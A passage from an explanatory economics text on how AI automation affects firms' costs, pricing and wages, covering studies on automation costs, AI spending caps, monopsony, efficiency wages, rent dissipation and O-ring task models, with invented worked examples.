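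The system's cost rises steeply with its accuracy because AI improves more slowly as firms add data and computing power. Li and colleagues trained an image model under 80 combinations of data, model size and task difficulty to estimate how accuracy grows. On a task with two possible answers, a small system could do 80 per cent of the visual work. A larger system, trained on four times as many images with 100 times as much computation, could do 91 per cent. With 500 possible answers, the same increase in images and computation raised the share from 35 to 75 per cent.

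A firm should therefore keep improving its system only while the next improvement saves more in pay than it costs. In the invented example below, three firms spend $25,000, $100,000 and $1 million a year on visual inspection, and each can buy the same inspection system at any of four levels of accuracy.

| Share of inspection automated | Yearly cost of the system | Net saving, $25,000 firm | Net saving, $100,000 firm | Net saving, $1 million firm |
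|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $30,000 | −$15,000 | $30,000 | $570,000 |
| 80% | $45,000 | −$25,000 | $35,000 | $755,000 |
| 90% | $65,000 | −$42,500 | $25,000 | $835,000 |
| 100% | $120,000 | −$95,000 | −$20,000 | $880,000 |

The smallest firm automates nothing. The middle one could buy a system that does everything, but it automates 80 per cent of the work and keeps people for the rest. The largest automates all of the work. Inspectors at the three firms may be equally good and equally paid, but the largest firm spreads the cost of the system over more work.

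Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy, using official wage data and a survey of 3,778 people about how often workers make mistakes. They estimate that if each firm builds its own system, firms would profit from automating work that accounts for 10.8 per cent of the pay for visual work. Partial automation makes up 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation 2.4. More than 99.99 per cent of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small.

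AI agents can also make early progress cheaply, after which further progress becomes expensive. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. From interviews with two regular contributors and a rating of past entries, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, to make the training 1 per cent faster. It then measured how much progress agents made as it spent more on them. Agents were better value than people only for budgets of up to $3,000, and for some models people were better value at every budget. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made significant improvements.

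A firm in this position does best to spend on agents until another dollar would buy as much progress from people, and then switch to people. METR's figures come from a single problem and a rough estimate of the cost of human effort. The agents also worked alone, so the test doesn't measure what people and agents could achieve together.

### When many firms share one system

Firms in Li and colleagues' model automate so little because each has to pay for its own engineers, data and computation. If all the firms in a narrowly defined industry use the same system, the share of visual work worth automating rises from 10.8 to 96.7 per cent. If one system serves the whole US economy, the share reaches 99.6 per cent, nearly all of it through full automation.

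Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation often lasts rather than leading to full automation. Their figures support this only when each firm builds its own system. Companies already buy language models as a shared service from providers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the figures for shared systems may be a better guide to where AI is heading.

The second set is an upper bound, though, because it assumes that one system can suit every firm that does the same task. Sharing a system reduces the cost of building it much more than the cost of fitting it into each firm. The support company, for example, must connect the AI to its own records even if thousands of other companies use the same model. Visual work is also a small part of the economy, so even with one system for everyone, the visual work worth automating accounts for less than 4 per cent of all US pay.

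### What the seller charges

Li and colleagues also assume that firms share a system at cost. In practice, the company that owns the system will want a profit, and it can charge more when the system saves its customers more.

The support company saves $2.70 a ticket when the usage fee is 50 cents, so the system saves it money on each ticket at any fee below $3.20. Before the company integrates the system, the seller must keep the fee low enough for the company to recover its $200,000 investment. Afterwards, a seller with no competitors could raise the fee almost to $3.20 without the company going back to answering by hand, and the company would never recover its investment. This is a reason to build a system that can switch between AI providers. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, warns that AI companies may be selling tokens below cost to attract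 customers, in which case fees could rise even without a monopoly.

A seller that raises its price loses some customers, so its best price depends on how many would leave. A seller maximises its profit when marginal revenue, which is price × (1 − 1/E_D), equals the cost of supplying one more unit. Rearranging this gives *Lerner's rule*:

(price − cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity of demand.

At an elasticity of 3, the best price is one and a half times the cost.

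Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, apply the rule to an imaginary AI that does an occupation's work at half the wage and belongs to a single company. If the workers earn $30 an hour, the AI costs $15 an hour to run. At first, the seller adds a markup of about 32 per cent and charges roughly $19.80. It can't add the full 50 per cent because customers can still hire workers with the same skill. As workers move to other occupations, at an assumed 4 per cent a year, this competition fades and the price rises towards $22.50. Customers' savings fall from about a third of the old wage to a quarter.

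Workers who stay must match the AI's price, so their pay falls to $19.80 before partly recovering. If the AI company had no market power, it would charge $15, and their pay would fall to that level too. Lehr and Restrepo therefore argue that an AI company's market power already gives workers some protection, at its customers' expense. When several AI companies compete, prices move closer to cost.

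Their figures depend on an elasticity of 3, which they took from research on goods other than AI. They use the result to argue against taxing AI to protect workers. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, so readers may want to treat that conclusion with some caution, though the paper also urges AI companies to charge less than the profit-maximising price.

### What firms pay for AI

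To estimate how much firms spend on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance work, Stevens compared firms that relied heavily on freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT's release in 2022 with firms that relied on them least. By the third quarter of 2025, the share of spending that went to marketplaces had fallen by 15 percentage points more among the heavy users than among the light users. The share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic had risen by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that the heavy users spent $0.03 on AI for every $1 they cut from freelance work. Firms that had relied moderately on marketplaces spent $0.30, though that estimate is much less certain.

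The true figure for the heavy users may be a little higher, since 0.8 divided by 15 is about $0.05. That is also more consistent than $0.03 with the 20- to 25-fold saving that Stevens reports.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the heavy users were already spending unusually large amounts on freelancers in late 2021. If some of them had hired freelancers for a single project, their spending would have dropped even without AI. Stevens acknowledges this difference but argues that the later fall was too large and too lasting for it to explain. Stevens also works for Ramp, whose customers provided the data.

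Even an accurate ratio would overstate the saving, because payment records cover only what firms pay AI companies. The support company pays 50 cents in fees to replace $6 of work, or about $0.08 per $1 of work replaced, but its agents' time raises the cost to $0.55. Stevens notes that the data also leave out the cost of running AI in-house and of the engineers who maintain it.

Many companies found in 2026 that AI was costing far more than they had planned. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, reports that corporate AI bills tripled even as token prices fell sharply, because agents call a model many times to complete one task. The heaviest users were spending $7,500 per employee a month. By comparison, the average American private-sector worker costs their employer about $8,100 a month, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' hourly figure, though the companies that use the most AI probably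 pay their staff more.

Companies responded by limiting what employees could spend on AI. *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Apple cut the limit for some engineers to $200 a day and plans to cut it to $25 for some teams. Uber set a cap of $1,500 a month per engineer after using up its annual AI budget in four months. Microsoft reduced its spending on Anthropic's Claude models by more than a third, from a projected bill of over $1 billion a year. Accenture pays for $29 of Claude a month per employee from central funds. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) reports that Accenture denies this is a firm limit, since projects can pay for more.

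A profit-maximising firm would have no reason to cap AI spending if every extra dollar brought in more than a dollar of margin. The caps suggest that managers doubt this or can't tell. Tilo quotes the software company Faros AI, which points out that a large bill may come from complex work, or from repeated failures and needlessly expensive models. A cap reduces both useful and wasteful spending. Companies have also begun automatically sending simple requests to cheaper models. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) quotes a consultant at Bain & Company who saw staff using one of Anthropic's most capable models to write emails. Cheaper models lower the usage fee, but the firm gains only if staff don't have to redo more of the answers.

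AI companies spend far more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, a researcher's eight-hour day is worth $1,200, half the median AI bill. OpenAI supplies its own models, so its cost may be much lower than the list price. If the list price included a 50 per cent markup, as in Lehr and Restrepo's long-run case, the median researcher's daily use would cost OpenAI $1,600.

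OpenAI pays for coding agents on top of its researchers' salaries, so the spending makes sense only if the agents help researchers achieve enough more to justify the added expense. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* shows that the company has kept increasing this spending. A support centre with a fixed number of tickets has no extra output to sell, so it can recover the cost of AI only by spending less on human agents.

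## Why pay rises above the minimum, and why that attracts automation

A firm can save money by replacing a joiner who earns $30 an hour with a machine that costs $26, but not by replacing an equally good joiner who earns $24. Pay therefore affects which jobs firms automate, and people who do the same work equally well often earn different amounts. Leaving benefits aside, the furniture workshop could pay its fifth joiner anything between the $18 an hour they could earn elsewhere and the $30 an hour of margin they add.

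### Competition between employers

If several workshops need joiners, and joiners will move for a few cents more, the wage ends up close to the $30 an hour that a joiner adds. A workshop that pays $25 soon loses its joiner to one that offers $26 and still gains $4 an hour.

Most people won't change jobs for a few cents more. They also care about their hours, colleagues and distance from home, as Balmaceda (2025) points out in *Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Labor Market Power*. An employer can therefore pay less than a worker's added margin without losing all its staff. Economists call this *monopsony power* and measure it by the *elasticity of labour supply to the firm*, E_S, which is the percentage increase in the number of people willing to work there when the firm raises pay by 1 per cent. The lower the elasticity, the more power the employer has.

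Suppose a warehouse employs 40 people at $24 an hour, and E_S is 4. Hiring a forty-first person means expanding the staff by 2.5 per cent, so the warehouse must raise pay by about 0.6 per cent, or 15 cents. If it pays everyone the same rate, the other 40 people also get 15 cents more, which costs $6. The new worker earns $24 but costs the warehouse $30. In general, one more worker costs the firm wage × (1 + 1/E_S). A firm that hires until this cost equals the added margin pays

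wage = added margin × E_S ÷ (1 + E_S).

At an elasticity of 4, workers get 80 per cent of what the last worker hired adds. At 1 they get half, and at 20 they get 95 per cent.

A firm's power over wages adds to any power it has over its prices. Card (2022) traces this "double wedge" to the economist Joan Robinson, who described it in 1933. If the elasticity of demand for a firm's product is also 4 and the firm uses no materials, an extra sale raises revenue by only 75 per cent of the price. The worker gets 80 per cent of that, or 60 per cent of what customers pay for the extra output.

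*Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein, 2022) estimates that workers in the average American manufacturing plant get 65 cents of each extra dollar they generate, which implies a labour supply elasticity just below 2. Employers' power over wages fell between the late 1970s and the early 2000s and has risen sharply since. For German manufacturers, *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) puts the average at 79 cents per euro. Workers without vocational training got about 45 cents, and those with training or a degree about 80. If firms also recover hiring and training costs from the gap between what workers generate and what they are paid, as the German data on worker deaths suggest, employers' power explains only part of that gap.

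Monopsony also leads firms to hire too few people, because hiring one more worker costs more than that worker's wage. *Labor Market Power* (Berger, Herkenhoff and Mongey, 2022) uses a model of the US economy to estimate that output is 20.9 per cent lower than it would be if workers were allocated efficiently.

### Bargaining

When a firm and a worker would both lose by parting, they can bargain over the difference. Economists often assume that each side gets what it would have without a deal, plus a fixed share of the gain from making one:

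wage = outside option + worker's share × (added margin − firm's fallback − outside option).

The firm's *fallback* is the profit it would make from the same work without this worker. If the workshop has no fallback and the worker's share is half, the joiner earns $18 + ½ × $12, or $24. If a rival raises the joiner's outside option to $22, the wage rises to $26. A union can increase the worker's share, because a strike costs the firm far more than one resignation.

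### Paying people enough to want to keep the job

A firm may also pay more than it must. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, consider a firm that can't always tell whether its staff are working hard. If workers could immediately find equally good jobs, they would lose little by being dismissed. The firm therefore pays a higher wage, called an *efficiency wage*, so that they have something to lose. When all firms do this, labour becomes more expensive and they employ fewer people. The resulting unemployment makes dismissal even worse for workers.

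The size of the premium depends on what a worker gains and loses by slacking. Slacking saves effort worth e dollars an hour until the firm catches the worker. If the firm catches a slacker at a rate of q a year, this takes 1/q years on average, so the gain is e/q.

A worker who is caught loses the hourly advantage of having a job, which is the wage minus unemployment benefit and effort. That advantage would not have lasted forever. People leave jobs for other reasons at a rate b, unemployed people find new ones at a rate a, and everyone discounts the future at an interest rate r. The loss is therefore

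(wage − benefit − e) ÷ (a + b + r).

The worker has no reason to slack if this loss is at least e/q. When unemployment is steady, as many people find jobs as leave them, which makes a + b equal to b/u, where u is the unemployment rate. Rearranging gives the *no-shirking condition*:

wage ≥ benefit + e + (e/q) × (b/u + r).

The benefit and the effort, e, add up to the wage that makes working as attractive as not working, and the last term is the premium above that wage. In the invented example below, the benefit is worth $14 an hour and the effort $4. The firm takes a year on average to catch a slacker, a tenth of workers leave their jobs each year, and unemployment and the interest rate are both 5 per cent.

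| | Premium | Lowest wage that prevents slacking |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $8.20 | $26.20 |
| The firm catches slackers twice as fast | $4.10 | $22.10 |
| Unemployment rises to 10 per cent | $4.20 | $22.20 |
| The benefit rises by $2 | $8.20 | $28.20 |
| Twice as many people leave each year | $16.20 | $34.20 |

As unemployment approaches zero, the required wage rises without limit, so in this model there is always some unemployment. The unemployed would work for less than $26.20, but firms turn them down because they would slack at that pay. Firms where slacking does more damage, or is harder to detect, pay more to identical workers.

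In theory, firms could avoid the premium by making new workers pay a deposit that they would lose if caught slacking, but firms rarely do this. Akerlof and Katz examined contracts without such deposits and found that, in various simple cases, paying a premium costs the firm less than tolerating slacking early in the contract.

### Automation that pays the firm and costs the economy

Efficiency wages, bargaining, licensing rules and social norms can all give workers a rent, which is pay above what they could earn elsewhere. A rent makes a worker more expensive to the firm but no more valuable elsewhere, so it can lead the firm to buy a machine that costs the economy more than it saves.

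Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) set out the condition for this in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in May 2026. For the same amount of work, automation is profitable but wasteful when

wage in this job > machine's cost > worker's wage elsewhere.

Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour, could earn $22 in another job and would add $22 of margin there. A machine can do the current job for $26. The firm saves $4 an hour by switching, and the worker moves to the other job and loses $8. The machine costs $26 an hour and frees a worker whose time is worth $22, so the economy is $4 an hour worse off.

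| Machine's hourly cost | Firm's saving | Worker's loss | Effect on the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 | none, as the firm keeps the worker | $0 | $0 |
| $26 | $4 | $8 | −$4 |
| $21 | $9 | $8 | +$1 |
| $12 | $18 | $8 | +$10 |

The worker loses the same amount whenever the firm automates, so whether automation is wasteful depends on how much the machine saves. Here, it is wasteful when the machine costs between $22 and $30. In the MIT News article *Study* (Dizikes, 2026), Acemoglu says, "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity."

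This holds only if the extra $8 is a rent. If the job pays more because it is dangerous or unpleasant, a worker who loses it gives up $8 of pay but also escapes the danger or unpleasantness, so replacing them with a $26 machine wastes nothing. A high wage that reflects a scarce skill isn't a rent either, since other firms would pay for the same skill.

Rents also influence which jobs firms automate first. If a machine that costs $26 can do two jobs equally well, and one pays $30 and the other $22, the firm automates only the $30 job. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that firms automate high-rent work disproportionately even if inventors are no more likely to develop machines for it. The people who lose those jobs move into work that pays little or no rent.

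### The evidence from 1980 to 2016

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this idea on 500 groups of American workers, sorted by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. They compared the groups' wages in the 1980 census with those in surveys from 2015 to 2017. They estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over by combining the number of its members who did routine jobs in each of 49 industries with the fall in each industry's labour share that they could attribute to robots, specialised machinery and software. The labour share is the part of an industry's income that goes to workers. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the wage scale had lost 15 to 20 per cent of their tasks.

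If automation removes rents, it should affect wages unevenly within a group of workers. The lowest-paid members have no rents to lose, so their wages should fall only because demand for the whole group's work has dropped. Better-paid members should lose their rents as well. Those at the very top may escape this extra loss if machines can't do their jobs. A graph of wage changes from the lowest-paid member to the highest-paid should therefore be U-shaped.

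For every 10 percentage points of its tasks that a group lost to automation, wages fell by about 16 per cent among its lowest-paid members. They fell by 25 to 30 per cent between the 70th and 90th percentiles, and at the 99th percentile by about as much as at the bottom. The pattern remained when Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for minimum wages and differences in working conditions.

The extra wage losses among a group's better-paid members also give an estimate of the rents. Losing 10 percentage points of its tasks lowered a group's average wage by 19 per cent, and these extra losses accounted for 3.7 points of that fall. If losing a tenth of the group's work reduced pay by 3.7 per cent in this way, the lost jobs must have paid about 37 per cent more than the workers' alternatives.

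Acemoglu and Restrepo checked this by measuring whether workers had moved out of high-rent jobs. They identified those jobs by several measures, including how much pay people lost after a layoff and how rarely they quit. Workers seldom quit a job that pays a rent, whereas higher pay for unpleasant work gives them no special reason to stay. They found that automation had moved people into jobs with higher quit rates. Estimates of the lost rent range from 19 to 45 per cent, with a central figure of 35 per cent.

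They attribute 52 per cent of the rise in wage inequality between groups to automation. Lost rents account for 10 percentage points of this, and lower demand for the groups' work accounts for the other 42. Automation raised the average real wage by 0.5 per cent over the 36 years, but would have raised it by about 4.5 per cent without the loss of rents. The real wages of men without a college degree fell by 8 per cent, rather than the 2.4 per cent they would have fallen without that loss.

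Automation's effect on productivity was also small. The cost savings alone would have raised the economy's output per unit of all inputs by 3 per cent, but moving people out of jobs where they added more to output cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of that gain, leaving an increase of 0.3 to 1.3 per cent while US productivity rose by 30 per cent.

### What the estimates depend on

The 60 to 90 per cent figure depends heavily on how much automation saved. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines cut the cost of a task by 30 per cent everywhere, a figure from research on industrial robots. In the $30 example, the machine would then cost $21. The firm gains $9 and the worker loses $8, so the worker's loss offsets 89 per cent of the gain. If the saving were 45 per cent, the machine would cost $16.50 and the same loss would offset only 59 per cent of the gain.

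The offset also depends on the size of the rent. The layoff data compare the same person's pay before and after a layoff, so using them is the best way to avoid mistaking a worker's ability for a rent. They give the second-lowest estimate, 20 per cent. At that size the offset is 60 per cent instead of 90, whereas a rent of 50 per cent would mean that automation had reduced productivity.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also assume that machines took over only routine tasks, and at the same rate for every group doing routine work in an industry. Generative AI may not follow this pattern. They found some signs that the loss of rents was greatest early in the period, as one would expect if firms automated the highest-rent jobs first. In their model, everyone who loses a job finds another, so if some people stay unemployed, the cost is higher than they estimate.

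The most important assumption is that rents, the part of pay above what workers could get elsewhere, don't shrink to save the job. This is assumed even though a worker who earns $30 and could get $22 elsewhere should be willing to accept $25 to avoid losing the job to a $26 machine.

### When the threat of a machine is enough

Whether the worker can accept a cut depends on where the rent comes from. If it comes from bargaining, the wage can fall. Suppose the $30 job adds $38 of margin an hour and the two sides split the gain equally, so the worker earns $22 + ½ × $16. If a machine that costs $26 an hour becomes available, the firm could make $12 an hour without the worker, so the bargained wage falls to $22 + ½ × ($38 − $12 − $22), or $24. The worker keeps the job, and the firm saves $6 an hour instead of the $4 it would have saved by buying the machine. The machine lowers the worker's pay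 without being installed, and no resources are wasted.

Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that such bargaining would avoid the waste. But if the $30 is an efficiency wage, the firm can't cut it without encouraging workers to slack, and if a national union contract sets the wage, one firm and one worker can't change it. In those cases the firm buys the machine. Their evidence suggests that pay did not adjust enough to prevent this. They find a similar loss whether they measure falling pay or workers' moves out of high-rent jobs, and the moves would explain much less of the loss if the threat of automation had mainly cut pay within jobs.

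Leduc and Liu (2023), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, included the threat of automation in a model of the US economy. A firm with a vacancy can hire a worker or, if the cost is low enough, automate the position. This option makes an unfilled vacancy more valuable, so the firm loses less if pay negotiations fail. The threat becomes stronger in a boom, when workers would otherwise win bigger raises, so wages rise less and hiring rises more. In the model, removing the threat makes the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people vary 36 per cent less relative to wages.

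The option to automate can also create jobs. A vacancy that a firm can either fill or automate is worth more, so firms open more vacancies and hire people for some of them. This matches Leduc and Liu's finding, in industry data from the past two decades, that when computing equipment became cheaper, industries more exposed to automation saw greater falls in both wages and unemployment. They acknowledge other explanations for weak wages, citing research that gives more weight to the decline of unions and the growing power of shareholders.

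Studies of workers also show signs of the threat, but their results differ on the role of unions. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) used US survey data and found lower wages in jobs that machines could do, even where firms had not automated them. The effect was larger where unions were stronger. Byambasuren found that exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over routine workers in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker. Both findings could be true, since American union members may have had more rent to lose, while German unions may have been better able to protect their members' rent. Byambasuren also based the measure of the threat on the number of robots that German industry installed, so it may partly capture the effects of robots already in use.

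### Does an employer's power over wages slow automation?

Employers with monopsony power pay lower wages, which should make machines less attractive to them. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo note that monopsony works like a tax on hiring and so encourages too much automation. Both claims hold in Balmaceda's model, where employers with more power automate less than they would in a competitive market but still more than is efficient.

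For example, suppose the warehouse with 40 workers at $24 an hour can use machines that each do one person's work for $27 an hour. Replacing everyone would cost $3 more per person, so it keeps most of its staff. But employing fewer people lets it pay those who remain less, just as hiring another person raises everyone's pay. With an elasticity of 4, its cheapest choice is to employ 26 people at $21.60 and use 14 machines, which saves about $20 an hour. This is wasteful because the 14 people it replaced were willing to do the work for $24 or less, and each machine costs $27.

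If rival employers instead pushed the wage up to $28, the warehouse would replace all 40 workers. That would not be wasteful, because they could earn $28 elsewhere. Low pay therefore protects 26 jobs at this warehouse that competition would have ended, while the firm automates the other 14 to keep pay low. In practice, firms seldom cut the pay of existing staff, so the warehouse might make these changes gradually, by not replacing people who leave and by giving smaller raises.

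Balmaceda finds some evidence that employer power slows automation. Companies that install robots are less likely to operate in US local labour markets where a few employers post most of the vacancies. A one standard deviation increase in this concentration is associated with a probability 5 to 7.5 percentage points lower, after allowing for population, income and industry. Across countries, manufacturers with more power over wages also import fewer robots, but the link is no longer statistically significant once Balmaceda allows for national income. These are correlations, so something else about places with few employers could explain them.

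### When AI makes careful work more expensive

AI can threaten a well-paid job without taking over any of its tasks. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, study jobs where the firm can see whether the work succeeded but not how much effort went into it. They assume that AI saves more effort on passable work than on careful work.

Suppose an analyst writes one report an hour, which earns the firm $60 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. If the analyst works carefully, the report is always right, but the effort costs the analyst the equivalent of $10. Careless work costs the equivalent of $4, and the report is right 80 per cent of the time. Not taking the job is worth $18 an hour to the analyst.

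To get careful work, the firm pays only for correct reports. If the pay is w, a careful analyst ends up with w − $10 and a careless one with 0.8w − $4 on average. Careful work is the better choice when 0.2w is at least $6, so the firm must pay $30. Fahn and colleagues' general formula is

wage for careful work = the larger of (careful effort − careless effort) ÷ (1 − q) and outside option + careful effort,

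where q is now the probability that careless work succeeds. Alternatively, the firm can accept careless work and pay a flat $22, which just covers the outside option and the effort.

Then AI lowers the cost of careful work to $9 and of careless work to $2.

| | Careful, before AI | Careless, before AI | Careful, with AI | Careless, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | $30 | $22 | $35 | $20 |
| Firm's profit | $30 | $26 | $25 | $28 |
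| Worker's pay minus effort | $20 | $18 | $26 | $18 |

Before AI, the firm pays for careful work. AI increases the temptation to be careless, so careful work would now cost the firm $35, and it switches to the flat wage instead. The firm earns $2 less than before and the worker is $2 worse off, although AI has made both careful and careless work easier.

The firm would be better off if nobody had AI, but it may be unable to keep the tools out, because each worker gains by using them at any given rate of pay. Fahn and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 40 per cent of companies had bought official AI chatbot subscriptions, while employees at more than 90 per cent were using personal ones for work.

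The result depends on the assumption about effort, which Fahn and colleagues base on studies from 2023 to 2025 where AI helped weaker performers most, for instance in writing and customer support. If a better tool made checking a report almost as easy as writing one, the result could reverse. With careful work at $5 and careless work at $3, the firm could get careful work for $23 and make $37. Their model predicts less performance pay and narrower pay differences in jobs whose tasks haven't changed, but these predictions still need testing.

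Fahn and colleagues argue that better outside options, such as higher unemployment benefits, would help to preserve well-paid jobs. In the example, the firm would keep paying for careful work with AI if the analyst's outside option were worth more than $21, because the flat wage for careless work would then be too expensive. Shapiro and Stiglitz were less favourable to benefits, which in their model force firms to pay more and hire fewer people. The conclusions differ because Shapiro and Stiglitz's firms punish slackers by dismissing them, which hurts less when benefits are higher, while Fahn and colleagues' firms withhold pay for failed work, which hurts as much whatever the benefits are.

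## How automating part of a job changes what the worker is worth

Firms usually automate some of a worker's tasks rather than the whole job at once. The worker keeps the rest, sometimes because the last part of the work would cost too much to automate. The worker may then add more or less margin than before, depending on how the remaining tasks relate to the automated ones.

### Why adding up tasks misleads

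Forecasts of how AI will affect jobs often start from an *exposure score*, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually take the tasks from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and rate AI's ability to do each one. In the best-known study, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that AI language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks done by about 80 per cent of American workers, and at least half of those done by 19 per cent. They counted a task as directly exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes. Imas stresses in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that these scores measure where AI can play a part in a job, not how much of the job will disappear.

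A job with a score of 80 per cent will not necessarily lose 80 per cent of its workers, though many readers assume it will. Suppose a consultancy employs ten analysts who divide their time equally between five tasks, and AI becomes able to do four of them. The fifth task used to take up the equivalent of two analysts' time, but two analysts will be enough only if nobody has to supervise the AI, clients want no more reports than before, and it is not worth spending more time on the fifth task.

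The need for supervision alone can change the result of the calculation. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that automation may add checking, repair and coordination, which ratings of single tasks leave out. The support company still needed five of its ten agents to check and redo the AI's drafts.

A score can also combine technologies that have different effects. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared patent text with descriptions of job tasks to separate inventions that save labour from those that make workers more productive. They found that exposure to labour-saving inventions reduced workers' earnings.

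### When the quality of each task multiplies

The fifth task may deserve more time if its quality affects the value of everything else. A table with perfect joints and ruined varnish is worth little. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to a single job. Output is the quality of each task multiplied together, and the quality of a task depends on how much time the worker gives it. A worker with h hours and n equally important tasks spends h/n hours on each. If each hour adds a units of quality, then

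output without machines = (a × h/n)^n.

Now a machine of quality θ takes over k of the tasks. The worker spreads the same h hours over the n − k tasks that are left, so

output with machines = θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k).

Comparing the two shows that output rises if

θ > ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k) × (a × h/n).

The last term is the worker's former quality on each task, and the term before it is always less than 1. A machine can therefore do a task worse than the worker did and still raise output, because the worker does the other tasks better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. To raise output, a machine that takes over one task of four needs 42 per cent of the worker's former quality, and one that takes over nine of ten needs 77 per cent.

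### How a worker's value rises and then collapses

In an invented example, a job has two tasks, and a worker who splits the day between them reaches a quality of 1 on each, so output is 1 × 1 = 1. A worker who spends the whole day on one task reaches 2 on it. A machine of quality m can do either task, and for simplicity it costs nothing to run. If it takes one task, the worker concentrates on the other and output is 2m. If machines do both tasks, output is m². The worker's contribution is the difference:

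2m − m².

This is 0.96 at m = 0.8, peaks at 1 when m = 1, and falls to zero at m = 2. When m is below 0.5, the worker does better without the machine, so output with the worker stays at 1. The table assumes that each unit of output earns the firm a margin of $40 an hour.

| Machine's quality | Output with the worker | Output without the worker | Worker's added margin | Worker's added margin if no machine can do the second task |
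|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 1 | 0 | $40.00 | $40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | $30.00 | $40 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.64 | $38.40 | $64 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | $40.00 | $80 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 | $30.00 | $120 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | $0.00 | $160 |

A poor machine lowers the worker's value at first, because the firm could still produce something if the worker left. Improving the machine from 0.5 to 1 makes the worker more valuable. Beyond 1, each improvement adds more to what machines produce alone than to what the worker and machine produce together, so the worker's value falls.

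The rise only brings the worker back to the $40 they added before the machine existed. Their value can go higher only if there is a task that machines can't do, as in the last column. An optimistic and a pessimistic forecast for the same job can therefore be the same except for whether machines will eventually do its last task.

The firm ends the job before the worker's contribution reaches zero. At a loaded cost of $28 an hour, the worker fails the hiring test once m passes about 1.55, even though the worker still raises output by 29 per cent. Raising m from 0.5 to 1.5 leaves the job in place, but a further rise to 1.6 ends it.

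Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may also have to automate several tasks together or none, because automating one task changes what the firm gains from automating another. Suppose machines of quality 1 cost $10 an hour each and customers won't pay for anything better than they get now. One machine would only add $10 to the firm's costs, since the firm would still need the worker for the other task. Two machines would replace the worker, so the firm would spend $20 an hour instead of $28.

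### Whether people use the freed time well

Chess is an example of the rise and fall. Coey (2026) notes that between 2005 and about 2014, the best human players with AI assistance outperformed both the best AI and the best humans playing alone. The example is about performance rather than pay, because chess players aren't on a payroll.

*Fortune* (2026) reports a similar prediction from the economist Pascual Restrepo. If AI advances in sudden leaps, workers whose tasks it can't yet do will earn large but temporary wage premiums, while others' wages fall suddenly. *Fortune* compares these premiums to the high pay of electricians and plumbers in 2026. But many of them are building data centres, and a construction boom would raise their pay regardless of how AI affected other jobs.

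Imas cites medicine, where US regulators have approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology and two-thirds of doctors use at least one AI tool, mainly for taking notes and supporting diagnosis. These tools help doctors and have not replaced them. That fits the O-ring model, but licensing rules and growing demand for scans could also explain why doctors have not been replaced.

A direct test would measure how long workers spend on the remaining tasks, and how well they do them, before and after a firm adopts AI. The Danish research on chatbot users comes closest, but it doesn't establish that people used the time they saved to do their other work better.

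The economists Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell, in *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, discuss several reasons why the mechanism may fail. A worker may take the freed time as leisure. In the example with a machine of quality 1, a worker who rested for half that time would reach a quality of only 1.5 on the remaining task. Output would be 1.5 instead of 2, and the worker would add $20 an hour, too little to keep the job. Skills may also not transfer between tasks. If height stopped mattering in basketball, tall players wouldn't become more agile. And a firm may find another way of making the product that doesn't depend on the same task. Fradkin and Benzell conclude that the O-ring model describes individual workers better than whole economies, where people and firms have more ways to adapt.

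### When AI does several steps in a row

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the order of a worker's tasks matters for AI because a person usually has to check its output. If AI does several steps in a row, which they call an *AI chain*, it passes its output from one step to the next and the person checks only the final result. Gans and Goldfarb treat the order of tasks as unimportant.

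Suppose a data scientist has to fetch some data and then write a report. Fetching the data takes 10 minutes by hand and writing the report takes an hour. Each check takes 10 minutes, AI does each step correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the data scientist has it try again whenever it fails. The average time for a chain is

time for one check ÷ probability that every step succeeds.

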